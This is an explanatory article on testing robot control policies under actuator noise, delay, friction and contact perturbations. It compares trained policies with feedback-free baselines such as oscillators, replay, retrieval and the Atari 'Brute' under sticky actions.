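# Robustness tests for control policies under actuator noise, delay, friction and contact perturbations

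## Control policies, feedback and where a machine can differ from its model

A control policy is a rule that turns what a machine senses into commands for its motors. In robotics, the rule is often a neural network. Engineers train it on recorded demonstrations, or by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings would move. To test the finished policy's robustness, they change something about the machine or its surroundings, such as the delay in its commands or the slipperiness of a surface, and measure how well the policy still performs.

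Engineers run robustness tests because a policy seldom operates on exactly the machine they trained it for. Gears wear, motors heat up, and people put objects down in slightly different places. The tests also help show why a policy scores well in its ordinary setting. It may be sensing and correcting its errors, but it may also be repeating one memorised motion that happens to fit, or the task may be so forgiving that almost any motion succeeds. The score does not distinguish these cases unless the conditions change.

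### The parts of the loop

Suppose a robot arm holds a peg above a block and has to push the peg into a slightly wider hole in the block. Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant. Here, the plant is the arm with its motors and sensors, the peg and the block. The state of the plant is its full physical configuration at one instant, including every joint angle and speed and the position of the block. The policy receives only an observation, the part of the state that the sensors report, such as a camera image and the measured joint angles. At each control step, the policy takes in an observation and outputs a command, which holds until the next step. At 50 steps a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds.

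The command is rarely a motor current. As Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, explain, real robots have one or more layers of low-level control between the policy and the motor. Suppose the peg policy outputs target joint angles. A low-level position controller, running faster than the policy, then turns each target $q^*$ into a torque, typically by a rule such as

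$$\tau = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the measured angle, $\dot q$ its speed, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ are fixed gains. The joint behaves as if a spring pulled it towards the target and a damper slowed it down. A spring under load stretches, and FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online companion to a control textbook, makes the corresponding point about controllers: a proportional term like $K_p(q^*-q)$ does not by itself drive the error to zero. With a heavier peg in its gripper the arm therefore settles a little below where the policy sent it. The difference between the commanded motion and the motion the machine makes is the execution error.

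An episode is one attempt, which ends when the peg is in the hole or time runs out. The success rate is the fraction of episodes that succeed. If the designers have defined a reward $r_t$ for each step, such as for bringing the peg closer to the hole, they can also report the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, sometimes with later rewards weighted less. Unlike the success rate, the return reflects partial progress, but it depends on how the designers defined the reward. Aljalbout and colleagues caution that two policies with the same success rate can differ a great deal in robustness.

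### Closed loop and open loop

In the *Introduction* to their textbook on feedback, Åström and Murray call a system closed loop when its parts form a cycle, each influencing the next, and open loop when that cycle is broken. One of their early examples is the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning balls move outward as the engine speeds up and so close the throttle. A closed-loop policy chooses its commands using current sensing, whereas an open-loop controller plays out commands fixed in advance. If a peg being inserted lands on the rim of its hole, a closed-loop policy can shift it sideways, while an open-loop sequence keeps pushing down.

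Feedback makes a system less sensitive to outside disturbances and to variation in its own components, which is the property robustness tests are used to measure. Åström and Murray also note that feedback can cause oscillation or runaway behaviour, and that it carries sensor noise into the motion. A perturbation such as camera noise can therefore degrade a closed-loop policy that uses the camera, but it has no effect on an open-loop policy.

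When an engineer replays a recorded list of joint targets on a robot with a low-level position controller, nothing at the policy's level responds to the peg or the hole, but the controller still corrects every joint many times a second. Robotics papers generally call this open loop because the term refers to the policy's level. The controller's corrections can compensate for a good deal of extra friction in a joint, which is one reason a replayed motion sometimes succeeds despite a perturbation that seems severe.

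Many current policies fall between the two extremes because they predict short sequences of commands, called action chunks, all at once. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the number of predicted commands the prediction horizon and the number the robot carries out before querying the policy again the execution horizon. Between queries the robot runs open loop, in some systems for half a second to a second. A shorter execution horizon lets the policy respond sooner but, as *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) points out, requires more computation and creates more joins between separately predicted chunks. At 50 commands a second and an execution horizon of 25, if a peg catches on the rim just after a query, the robot keeps pressing it for almost half a second before any new observation can affect the commands.

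Chunks are standard in recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) for handling objects. A VLA is a large network that maps camera images and a written instruction, usually with the robot's joint readings, to commands. Developers start from a model pretrained on images and text from the web and fine-tune it to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the name of this approach to a model called RT-2. Some VLAs run only a few times a second, while the robot needs tens of commands a second, so their developers also have a practical reason to use chunks.

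### Where perturbations enter

Three equations describe the whole loop:

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\; a_{t-d} + \eta_t;\; \theta\big), \qquad o_t = h(s_t) + \nu_t, \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t).$$

The function $f$ represents the physics and gives the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$, the command that reaches the motors, and the physical parameters $\theta$, such as masses, friction coefficients and motor strength. The command that reaches the motors is the one the policy issued $d$ control steps earlier, plus an error $\eta_t$. The function $h$ represents the sensors, and $\nu_t$ is the sensing error. For a camera, adding $\nu_t$ is a simplification, because blur is not simply added to the image. The policy $\pi$ turns the observation $o_t$ into the command $a_t$. A policy with memory also uses earlier observations.

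The nominal condition is the unperturbed setting in which engineers normally train and score the policy. It consists of particular values $d_0$ and $\theta_0$, a usual range of starting states $s_0$, and the noise present in ordinary operation. It need not be ideal. If every training episode had a delay of two steps, then a two-step delay is nominal and a test with no delay is a perturbation.

| Entry point | Symbol | What happens to the peg |
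|---|---|---|
| Command | $\eta_t$ | The joint targets reaching the motors differ slightly from those the policy sent, and the peg wavers on its way down |
| Timing | $d$ | The arm acts on each command 60 ms late and goes on pushing after the peg has touched the rim |
| Body and surface | $\theta$ | The peg is heavier, or a rougher hole grips it halfway in |
| Position | $s_0$ | The block lies 3 mm to the left of its usual place |
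| Sensing | $\nu_t$ | The camera shows the hole 3 mm to the left of its true place |

The last two rows are easy to confuse but test different things. If the block has moved and the camera is accurate, a closed-loop policy can reach the new position, while a replayed motion misses. If the block is in place but the camera is wrong, the replayed motion succeeds, while a policy that relies on the camera goes to the wrong place unless it can also use touch. A test report that gives only "3 mm of position error" doesn't specify which of the two the tester applied.

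Benchmark software divides the loop in much the same way. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, attach what they call disruptors to the observation, the action and the environment. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, add timing as a separate entry point, along with changes to the scene or the goal, and distinguish several kinds of timing fault. Commands can arrive late, and so can observations, in which case the policy receives $h(s_{t-k})$ instead of $h(s_t)$. The control step can also lengthen. A simulator advances the physics in substeps shorter than the control step (in one of their tasks, four substeps of 2 ms make a step of 8 ms), and the test varies how many substeps one command has to last. At $t=0$ a delayed motor has no earlier command to carry out, so their software repeats the first command until the buffer has filled.

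The symbols do not specify how often the tester redraws a random value. If $\eta_t$ changes at every step, the peg trembles, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the tester draws $\eta$ once and holds it for the episode, the arm is offset in the same direction throughout, and the offset persists unless some part of the controller detects and removes it. Two tests with the same entry point and magnitude can therefore require quite different corrections from feedback.

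Sensing errors have a peculiarity of their own, which *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) sets out in a short derivation. An error in sensing reaches the plant only by way of the command, so it has an equivalent command error,

$$\eta'_t = \pi\big(h(s_t)+\nu_t\big) - \pi\big(h(s_t)\big).$$

If the policy is linear with gain $K$, a sensing error $\nu_t$ changes the command by $K\nu_t$, so a bounded sensing error produces a bounded command error. No such bound holds in general for a neural network. The same 2 mm error might leave the command almost unchanged or switch the policy from pushing to searching. The same camera noise can therefore disturb two policies' motor commands by very different amounts. Adding noise directly to the commands avoids this problem, provided both policies issue the same kind of command.

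### The simulator and the machine

Most of these tests take place in simulation, where an engineer can set $\theta$ or $d$ exactly and repeat an episode at will. The simulator's $f$ and $h$ differ from those of the real machine. Aljalbout and colleagues call this difference the reality gap and distinguish it from the performance gap, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the policy's expected return in simulation or on the real machine. They argue that closing the reality gap completely is neither practical nor necessary, because a policy that tolerates the differences will still transfer. This is the main argument for testing robustness in simulation.

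Some of the differences come from wrong values of $\theta$. Friction, for example, is hard to measure and drifts as parts wear and warm up. Other differences come from the form of $f$, and changing $\theta$ cannot remove them. Simulators commonly reduce contact to a few points, with simplified friction or with springs and dampers in place of solid surfaces, whereas real materials deform and real friction varies with sliding speed. Most of the difficulty in the peg task comes from contact with the rim and walls of the hole, so doubling a friction coefficient at best approximates the effects of a real hole.

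Simulated motors often deliver the requested torque at once, while real ones lag and have play in their gears. These faults need their own error models. The manufacturer's firmware may also filter or limit commands in ways the user cannot inspect. Zeng and colleagues note that simulated experiments usually step the physics and the policy in turn, so the simulated world pauses while the network computes. A real arm keeps moving during that time. Aljalbout and colleagues observe that many simulators add independent Gaussian noise of fixed size to sensor readings, although real sensor noise depends on the state and is correlated over time.

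### Perturbations seen in training and perturbations first met at test

Domain randomization is one way to prepare a policy for these differences. Engineers randomly vary $\theta$ in the simulator during training, typically from episode to episode, so that the policy learns to cope with a whole range of values instead of just one. According to He and Xu's *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), Tobin and colleagues introduced the visual form in 2017, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and Peng and colleagues extended the method in 2018 to mass, friction, damping and latency.

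A policy trained with variation may already have seen the kind of perturbation used to test it. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes familiar perturbations from new ones by defining three versions of each simulated task. Every parameter keeps its default value in the first version, varies at random within an interval around the default in the second, and falls above or below that interval in the third. A policy trained on the second version has to interpolate when tested on that same version and extrapolate when tested on the third.

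Whether a condition counts as seen during training depends on the policy as well as on the test. Chen and colleagues compare five policies on a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, with commands arriving 20 to 80 ms late. Three of the policies were trained with random delays of 20 to 60 ms, and two were trained only in the nominal condition. A delay of 40 ms is therefore within the training range of only the first three, and 80 ms is outside the range of all five.

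Suppose two peg-insertion policies each succeed in 80 of 100 episodes with friction at twice its nominal value. The first was trained with friction ranging from half to three times nominal, and the second only at the nominal value. The first policy's score shows that training found some behaviour that works at this friction. That behaviour may be a single gentle motion that suits every value in the range or, if the policy has memory, an adjustment to the friction it infers from recent movement. Neither gives much reason to expect 80 successes at five times nominal friction, or under a delay that was not varied in training. This hardly matters to a buyer whose holes all fall within the training range, because the score measures the performance that buyer needs.

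The second policy was not trained for doubled friction. Its 80 successes could mean that its feedback corrects errors whatever their cause, which would be the more interesting finding. They could equally mean that friction at this level makes little difference to the task. Running a controller without feedback under the same condition would help distinguish these explanations. Similarly, a failure at a friction level the policy trained on points to a shortcoming of the training or the network, while a failure at an unfamiliar level may show only that the policy was not trained for it.

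Perturbations a policy saw in training are easy to distinguish from unseen ones when engineers write down their randomization ranges. The distinction is less clear for policies trained on demonstrations from real robots, because the recordings include whatever friction and delay the hardware had at the time, usually unmeasured. For vision-language-action models (VLAs), it can be nearly impossible to make. Kadam and Parsa found that a large share of the papers they surveyed describe their training data in incompatible units or do not quantify it at all, so calling a perturbation "unseen" for such a model is partly a guess.

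## Checking whether the task can be done without feedback

Before adding perturbations, a tester should run feedback-free baselines, which are controllers that ignore current sensor readings, and score them the same way as the trained policy. These baselines may send random commands, move the joints in a fixed rhythm, or replay a recorded sequence of commands. If one of them does about as well as the policy, the policy's score is not evidence that it corrects errors.

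A retrieval baseline looks up recorded situations that resemble the current one and reuses the commands that followed them. Each lookup uses sensor readings, so a high score does not show that the task can be done without feedback. Retrieval is instead a test for generalisation, since its score shows how well a controller can do by recombining demonstrated motions without a trained policy.

### Building the four baselines

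For the random baseline, the tester draws each command from the range available to the policy. The resulting score gives a low reference point for the other scores. Random commands redrawn fifty times a second largely cancel out and leave an arm trembling in place, so it helps to add one run that holds each random command for half a second and another that holds a single pose throughout. Holding still can score surprisingly well when the reward is for staying upright.

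Fixed oscillators suit walking, swimming and other repeating motions. Each joint follows a wave, and an optimiser adjusts the size, speed and relative timing of the waves between episodes until the return stops rising. Within an episode, the waves do not change in response to what happens to the robot.

Replay needs only a log of the commands from a successful episode, and it can be used in two ways. Suppose the tester has saved the joint targets from twenty successful peg insertions. Playing each recording from its own starting state measures how easily small physical differences make a previously successful motion fail. Playing one recording from every starting state in the test measures whether a single memorised motion is enough for the task, and only this success rate is comparable with the policy's. The tester should choose that recording on a separate set of starting states, because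 picking the best of twenty on the test states would overstate its success rate. In a deterministic simulator, every recording succeeds from its own starting state. This is one reason some benchmarks randomise execution, for instance with sticky actions, where the simulator sometimes repeats the previous command instead of applying the new one.

For retrieval, the tester needs a set of demonstrations and a way to measure how similar two observations are. All four baselines should use the same low-level controller as the policy, because otherwise a difference in scores may come from the controller.

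### Oscillators that compete with trained policies

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, applied the oscillator baseline to five of the most widely used simulated tasks in reinforcement learning. The tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and in each one a simple body has to move forward. Joint $i$ receives the target angle

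$$q_i^* = b_i + a_i \sin(\theta_i + \varphi_i).$$

$a_i$ is the size of the swing, $b_i$ its centre, and $\varphi_i$ the joint's timing relative to the others. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one frequency while the sine is positive and at another during the rest of the cycle. All joints share these two frequencies, which let a leg move at one speed through the air and another on the ground. The equation contains no measured quantities, so a computer could calculate every target before the robot moves. An evolutionary search finds the dozen or so parameters from episode returns alone. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the search took two minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 80 minutes for SAC, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in the comparison.

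The table gives mean returns over ten runs for the oscillators and for neural networks trained with SAC and with PPO, another standard algorithm. Each run lasted a million simulated steps, except in the last column, where the oscillators ran for three million.

| Task | SAC | PPO | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4514 | 796 | 1235 | 2130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10538 | 1770 | 2400 | 4003 |
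| Hopper | 4039 | 1817 | 1241 | 2056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3192 | 1817 | 1508 | 2500 |

Overall the oscillators perform comparably to PPO, while SAC scores far higher on every task except Swimmer. (The paper prints identical PPO figures for Hopper and Walker2d, which looks like a copying error.) A Swimmer score of 334 is therefore no evidence that feedback helps, but a HalfCheetah score of 10,000 is well beyond anything the oscillators reached. Even with all joints moving in step at one frequency, the oscillators still scored 2221 on HalfCheetah.

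The Ant row needs careful reading because the standard reward includes a point for every step on which the robot has not fallen. An Ant that stands still for a full 1,000-step episode therefore scores roughly 1,000, which is more than PPO's average and not far below the oscillators' 1235. Raffin and colleagues used a random policy to set the zero of their normalised scores, but a motionless policy would have been a more informative baseline for this task.

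Raffin and colleagues then added noise to one entry of the observation, replaced that entry with zero, or fixed it at a large constant. The SAC policies deteriorated quickly, the PPO policies deteriorated less, and the oscillators were unaffected. When the researchers retrained SAC with noise on the same entry, it learned to ignore that entry and became much more robust. The ordinary SAC policies had therefore been relying on an input that the task did not require.

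Observation noise doesn't affect the oscillators because they are open-loop, so their immunity to it isn't evidence of robustness. A test with only this kind of noise would rank an open-loop controller first. The immunity also depends on where the noise is added, since the low-level controller beneath the oscillators still uses joint readings, and those were exact. The trained policies command torques directly in these tasks, without a low-level controller. Raffin and colleagues regard the low-level controller as part of the environment.

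Pushes did reduce the oscillators' performance. In this test, a force of 5 newtons struck the robot in a random direction on 5% of the steps, about 50 times an episode. The oscillators cannot detect that the robot has tipped, so they continue the same rhythm.

A more direct way to look for feedback is to measure how much each sensor reading influences a policy's commands. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) did this for a simulated four-legged robot. Joint positions, body orientation, and the body's linear and angular velocity accounted for about 80% of the total influence. But a policy may use a reading that the task doesn't require, as SAC's sensitivity to a dispensable reading shows. Yu and colleagues also retrained policies on subsets of the readings. Policies with only the four influential kinds performed about as well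 as policies with all nine, while removing influential ones cut performance or made learning fail. Retraining gives better evidence of what the task requires, but these results don't show how well a robot could do with no readings at all.

Raffin and colleagues also tested both kinds of controller on a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with eight joints and springs between its motors and legs. They trained in a simulation that modelled the springs but not the motors' dynamics, and they used no domain randomisation. The SAC policy ran at 0.81 m/s in simulation but only 0.04 m/s on the robot. The oscillators slowed from 0.55 to 0.36 m/s, which was still the fastest walk recorded on that robot. SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that the real motors could not follow, whereas the oscillators' sine waves are smooth by construction. A policy that is almost 50% faster in simulation can therefore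 be much slower on hardware. The experiment doesn't show that feedback transfers badly in general, because an engineer would normally randomise the simulator or penalise jerky commands before trying a policy on a robot.

### What replay rates measure

Published replay rates range from zero to 100%. Much of the spread comes from what the researchers replayed, and from which starting state.

*DexArena* (Ping, Hu et al., 2026) reports a replay test on 30 short simulated tasks for robot hands, such as opening a drawer or inserting a plug. Human operators controlled the robot with instrumented gloves, and the researchers kept the successful episodes. They restored each episode's starting state in a fresh copy of the simulator, sent the recorded joint targets one by one, and counted a success if the task's condition became true at any step. On replay, 3222 of the 4112 recordings (78%) succeeded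 again. The rate is about 84% when the 30 tasks are weighted equally, because the harder tasks contributed more recordings.

Replayed recordings succeeded 98% of the time on average for opening and closing things, 65% for insertion and assembly, and 38% for scooping a tomato with a spoon. Across the tasks, success tended to fall as the hand spent a larger share of the time touching the object (rank correlation −0.58). This is partly because the simulator's solver keeps internal variables about contacts that the researchers could not restore, so each replay began with a tiny discrepancy. The discrepancy hardly mattered in free motion, but during contact it could grow until the spoon missed the tomato. The human operator would have seen the drift and corrected it.

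These replays begin from each recording's own start, so they measure sensitivity to small errors but don't show that one motion would work from other starts. Replays of typing a fixed sequence of five keys succeeded 97% of the time, yet five of the six policies that Ping and colleagues trained never completed that task from randomised starts, and the sixth completed it 32% of the time. A low replay success rate is more informative, because if identical commands fail on most attempts from nearly the same start, as with the tomato, something has to correct the motion along the way.

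On a physical robot, the starting state is never quite the same twice. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, returned objects to their positions in a demonstration and replayed the motor commands 20 times per task on a two-armed robot. Replay flipped a fried egg every time, successfully wiped a plate in 50% of attempts and peeled a cucumber in 40%. It also completed 46% of the cuts through celery. The egg and the plate were the same props as in the demonstration, while the cucumbers and celery were substitutes of similar shape and at least as large.

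A policy that Zheng and colleagues trained from scratch, using cameras and touch, reached 95% on the egg, 100% on the plate, 75% on the cucumber and 50% on the celery. The plate results are the strongest evidence that feedback helps. Replay failed half the time even with the same object in the same place, perhaps because wiping requires steady pressure throughout. The egg results show no need for feedback under these conditions. Replay even beat one of their fine-tuned VLAs, which also had touch input, on three of the four tasks. That VLA flipped the egg in 25% of trials and peeled the cucumber in 15%. Some of replay's advantage comes from easier starts, because objects were carefully repositioned for replay but not for the policies, which followed the ordinary test protocol. Testing the policies from the repositioned starts too would have shown how much.

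Replay succeeded much less often in simulation with displaced objects. In *Dexterous Robot Manipulation from Human Demonstrations via Contact-Anchored Retargeting*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded hand motions after perturbing the set-up by up to 10% of the object's size. A rollout failed if an object strayed more than 3 cm from its recorded path. On average over 14 objects, 7.26% of replay attempts succeeded. A learned residual policy, which adds small corrections to the same recorded motion at each step, raised the success rate to 59.31%.

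Feedback about the displacement may not explain the whole difference, because the recordings came from motion capture of human hands, which registers positions but not forces. The simulated hand had never performed these motions successfully, so many would probably have failed even with every object in place. Measuring the replay rate without displacement would separate the two causes. In a related experiment, Yang and colleagues converted 200 such motions for four different robot hands, and replay succeeded in 0.5% of episodes on one hand and 50% on another. With residual corrections, the success rates on all four hands were between 76% and 83%. Because a replay rate depends on both the recording and the machine, a tester who wants to learn about the task should replay commands that have already worked on the machine under test.

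### Retrieval on the LIBERO benchmark

Developers of VLAs commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with about 50 demonstrations each, where recent models exceed 95% success. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, asked how much of that a lookup can achieve. They stored every second frame of 1,693 demonstrations, some 137,000 entries in all, each with the chunk of commands that followed it. Given a current observation $q$, their controller finds the $k$ nearest entries and averages their chunks $\mathbf a_i$:

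$$\pi(q) = \sum_{i \in \mathcal N_k(q)} \alpha_i\, \mathbf a_i, \qquad
\alpha_i = \frac{e^{-d(q,i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal N_k(q)} e^{-d(q,j)/\tau}}.$$

The distance $d$ sums differences in the camera images, the robot's joint readings, the written instruction, the elapsed time and the recent history. An off-the-shelf network not trained on robot data compares the images. A smaller $\tau$ gives the closest entries more weight. The main version uses $k=13$, takes at most one entry from each demonstration, and repeats the lookup at every control step.

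The repeated lookup makes this a closed-loop controller. If the arm has drifted to the left, the nearest entries tend to be moments when a demonstrator's arm was also too far left, and the commands that followed move the arm back. The controller can correct an error only if the demonstrations include a correction for a similar one.

Retrieval succeeded 91.7% of the time over 2,000 episodes on 40 tasks. Grachev and colleagues then ran the retrieval method and nine public VLAs on 420 variants from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that changes the cameras, lighting, wording, layout and other features of the same tasks. The table shows the results for retrieval and five of the VLAs.

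| Controller | LIBERO (%) | LIBERO-Plus (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 97.7 | 85.5 | 12.2 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5 | 82.6 | 14.9 |
| Retrieval | 91.7 | 82.4 | 9.3 |
| X-VLA | 94.5 | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| SmolVLA | 82.2 | 27.9 | 54.3 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 90.6 | 25.7 | 64.8 |

Retrieval had the smallest drop of all the policies and finished ahead of seven of the nine VLAs. With 420 episodes, chance can move a score near 82% by three or four points either way, so the difference between retrieval's drop and that of $\pi_{0.5}$ may be due to chance. Retrieval's lead over the bottom three rows is far too large for that, but those rows may understate what the models can do. Grachev and colleagues tested public checkpoints as released, and some, including SmolVLA, scored below their developers' own figures even on ordinary LIBERO.

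Retrieval's success rate depended heavily on the type of change. It succeeded on 98% of the variants with altered instructions and 97% of those with altered backgrounds. Its success rate fell to 58% when the robot started in a different pose and to 67% when objects were rearranged, compared with 78% and 83% for $\pi_{0.5}$. A recorded motion still works when the instruction or background changes, as long as the controller recognises the scene, but a new pose or layout calls for a somewhat different motion. Grachev and colleagues acknowledge that LIBERO-Plus mostly leaves the required motions unchanged, and that LIBERO's dense demonstrations favour retrieval.

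They also removed parts of the controller one at a time. Success on LIBERO fell to 78.6% with only the nearest entry and to 77.4% with a tenth of the demonstrations. Without the written instruction, it fell to 64.6%, and to 8.8% on a group of tasks that share one scene, where the robot has no other way of knowing what to do. Leaving out the elapsed time made almost no difference. The controller is therefore not just replaying a motion on a timer, and citing its 91.7% as a replay rate would be misleading.

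It is harder to tell whether the VLAs themselves do something like retrieval. The researchers could compare eight VLAs on LIBERO, and the commands of five were closer to the lookup's prediction than held-out human demonstrations were. That fits memorisation, but a policy that had learned the task properly would also produce commands close to good demonstrations. A VLA that scores 94% on LIBERO is about two points above the baseline controller, which has no trained policy, and only that margin is evidence of generalisation.

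### When an open-loop solution is the right one

An engineer may reasonably object that this check treats simple controllers as cheating. If oscillators walk well enough, their success reflects the walking task, not a fault in the oscillators. They also need little computation, produce smooth commands and have no camera that could fail. Raffin and colleagues make this case, but they concede that an open-loop walker cannot recover from a fall, and they favour combining a fixed rhythm with feedback.

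Some manipulation tasks can also be done after a single look at the scene. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) built a controller that looks once and retrieves the most similar demonstration. It then estimates the object's position, moves the gripper to the matching place, and replays the rest of the demonstration open loop. In controlled trials on a real robot, objects were placed anywhere in an 80 by 45 cm area. With three demonstrations per task, the method outperformed every alternative they tried, including neural-network policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task. They expect a single end-to-end network to overtake it given enough data, since the gap narrowed between 10 and 50 demonstrations. The method also relies on a tool sitting in the gripper just as it did in the demonstration, so a peg that had slipped sideways would miss its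 hole.

This controller suggests a useful addition to plain replay, in which the system observes the scene once before replaying the motion. Plain replay fails on a displaced block whether the task needs continuous correction or only a correct starting position. If replay after one observation matches the trained policy, the task needs sensing before the motion and little during it. Moving the block before the episode begins then can't show whether the policy uses feedback during the motion. To test that, the tester has to disturb the motion after it has started, for example by shifting the block while the peg is descending.

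## Perturbations that expose memorised motion

A perturbation exposes memorised motion if it makes a controller that replays motion fail but has little effect on one that reacts. Shifting the block during the peg's descent does this. Locking a joint would stop both controllers, and repainting the table would not affect the replayed motion, so neither change would reveal which kind of controller was running.

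To put a number on this, the tester scores the candidate policy $\pi$ and a feedback-free baseline $b$ with and without the perturbation. Each controller's retention is its perturbed score divided by its nominal score, and the discrimination of the perturbation is the difference:

$$D = \frac{J_{\text{pert}}(\pi)}{J_{\text{nom}}(\pi)} - \frac{J_{\text{pert}}(b)}{J_{\text{nom}}(b)}.$$

If the peg policy falls from 90 successes in 100 to 81, and replay falls from 60 to 6, they retain 90% and 10%, and $D$ is 80 percentage points. A value near zero means both controllers lost about the same share of their scores, and a negative value means the baseline lost a smaller share. Retention makes sense only for a score with a meaningful zero, such as a success rate. The baseline must also perform reasonably well in the nominal condition, because the score of a controller that already fails can't fall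 much further.

A low $D$ can mean either that the test is weak or that the candidate has itself memorised a motion. It therefore helps to try a perturbation first on two controllers whose workings are known. The clearest example comes from video games.

### The Brute and sticky actions

The Arcade Learning Environment is a collection of Atari 2600 games for testing learning algorithms. In its early versions, almost every game was deterministic, so the same joystick moves from the same start always gave the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that takes advantage of this determinism. It stores every history of moves and screens it has visited in a branching tree. Without randomness, a single visit to a branch shows what score it leads to, and the algorithm works backwards from the ends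 of the branches to find the best continuation. It then replays the best sequence found so far, with an occasional random move to search for a better one. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

To defeat such memorisation, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At each step the game executes the player's chosen action $a_t$ or repeats whatever it executed on the step before:

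$$A_t = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma,\end{cases} \qquad \varsigma = 0.25.$$

The perturbation was meant to make the executed action depend only on the current choice and the previous executed action. It also had to work without changing the emulator or making the games harder for algorithms that don't exploit determinism.

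A new action starts $k$ steps late with probability $(1-\varsigma)\varsigma^k$. (The formula in the paper has $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ exchanged.) With $\varsigma = 0.25$, three quarters of actions start on time, and the average delay is a third of a step. Players in these experiments usually choose an action only once every four or five frames, while the stickiness applies to each frame. The chance that a new choice has no effect within four frames is $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%, so a reactive player keeps nearly all its control. A memorised sequence cannot correct for even a one-frame delay, and the chance that 20 successive changes of action all start on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%.

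The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that learns to predict from the screen how many points each action will bring. The scores are averages over the last 100 episodes of a 50-million-frame training run.

| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky | Brute retains | DQN retains | $D$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6909 | 308 | 3501 | 3123 | 4% | 89% | 85 |
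| Beam Rider | 1132 | 428 | 4687 | 4552 | 38% | 97% | 59 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 0% | 98% | 98 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1397 | 1431 | 13% | 102% | 89 |
| Space Invaders | 1432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 10% | 102% | 92 |

On Asterix, the Brute scored almost twice as much as DQN in the deterministic game. With sticky actions, it kept about 4% of its score ($308/6909$), while DQN kept about 89% ($3123/3501$) and scored ten times as much as the Brute. Machado and colleagues also tested a simpler learner, with a linear model in place of a network, which kept between 81% and 99% of its score on the five games. Freeway has the largest $D$ but is the least informative row, because the Brute had hardly learned to play it.

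These figures compare learning algorithms rather than finished policies, because each algorithm, including DQN, was retrained from scratch with sticky actions. Applying sticky actions only to a finished policy is a harsher test, and testers should expect lower retention. In *Dopamine*, a software framework that turns sticky actions on by default, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) found that sticky actions also typically reduce the scores of two learned players, DQN and its successor Rainbow, though Rainbow still outscored DQN.

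### Delays, random actions and random starts

A random delay resembles a sticky action, but the player cannot interrupt it. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by hopping off the edge. Under sticky actions, a player close to the edge can switch to standing still, and the switch will probably take effect before the next hop. Under a random delay, the game continues the old action until the delay ends, whatever the player chooses. The delay therefore harms reactive players as well as memorised sequences, which lowers $D$. Replacing some actions with random ones has the same drawback, since a single random hop can lose a life.

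Random starting states don't reduce a reactive player's control, but most of the determinism remains. A common method is to begin each episode with a random number of idle steps, from 0 to $k$. With $k = 30$ there are only 31 possible beginnings, and each leads into a fully deterministic game. A method like the Brute can memorise a good sequence of actions for each beginning and use the first few screens to choose the right one. Machado and colleagues add that idle steps make no difference in Freeway. Starting from moments in recorded human play gives more varied situations, but the game is still deterministic after the start.

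Robot benchmarks can have the same weakness. The lookup controller reached 91.7% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are its training tasks with changes in the objects' starting positions too small to see.

### Moving the object and moving the arm

Sticky actions are a weaker test for many robot arms. If a replayed motion consists of absolute joint targets, repeating one target leaves the arm a step behind, and the next target brings it back to the recorded path. Absolute targets also undo much of the effect of a changed starting pose, because the low-level controller pulls the arm onto the path at the start. If the commands are relative movements, the initial offset persists throughout the motion. Moving the object defeats replay with either kind of command, provided the object moves farther than the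 gripper's opening can accommodate.

Zhou and colleagues displaced objects by increasing amounts and measured the success of three VLAs. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units on the paper's scale, while the newer $\pi_{0.5}$ kept some success up to about 0.4. The researchers also removed the target object. A model told to put the salad dressing in the basket still made the grasp where the dressing usually stood. It picked up alphabet soup when that was there instead, and it made nearly the same motion when the instruction was replaced with "xxx". No controller can fetch an absent object, so this test shows where the arm goes rather than how much success the policy retains. The paper describes individual episodes and gives no rates, so these examples don't show how common the behaviour is.

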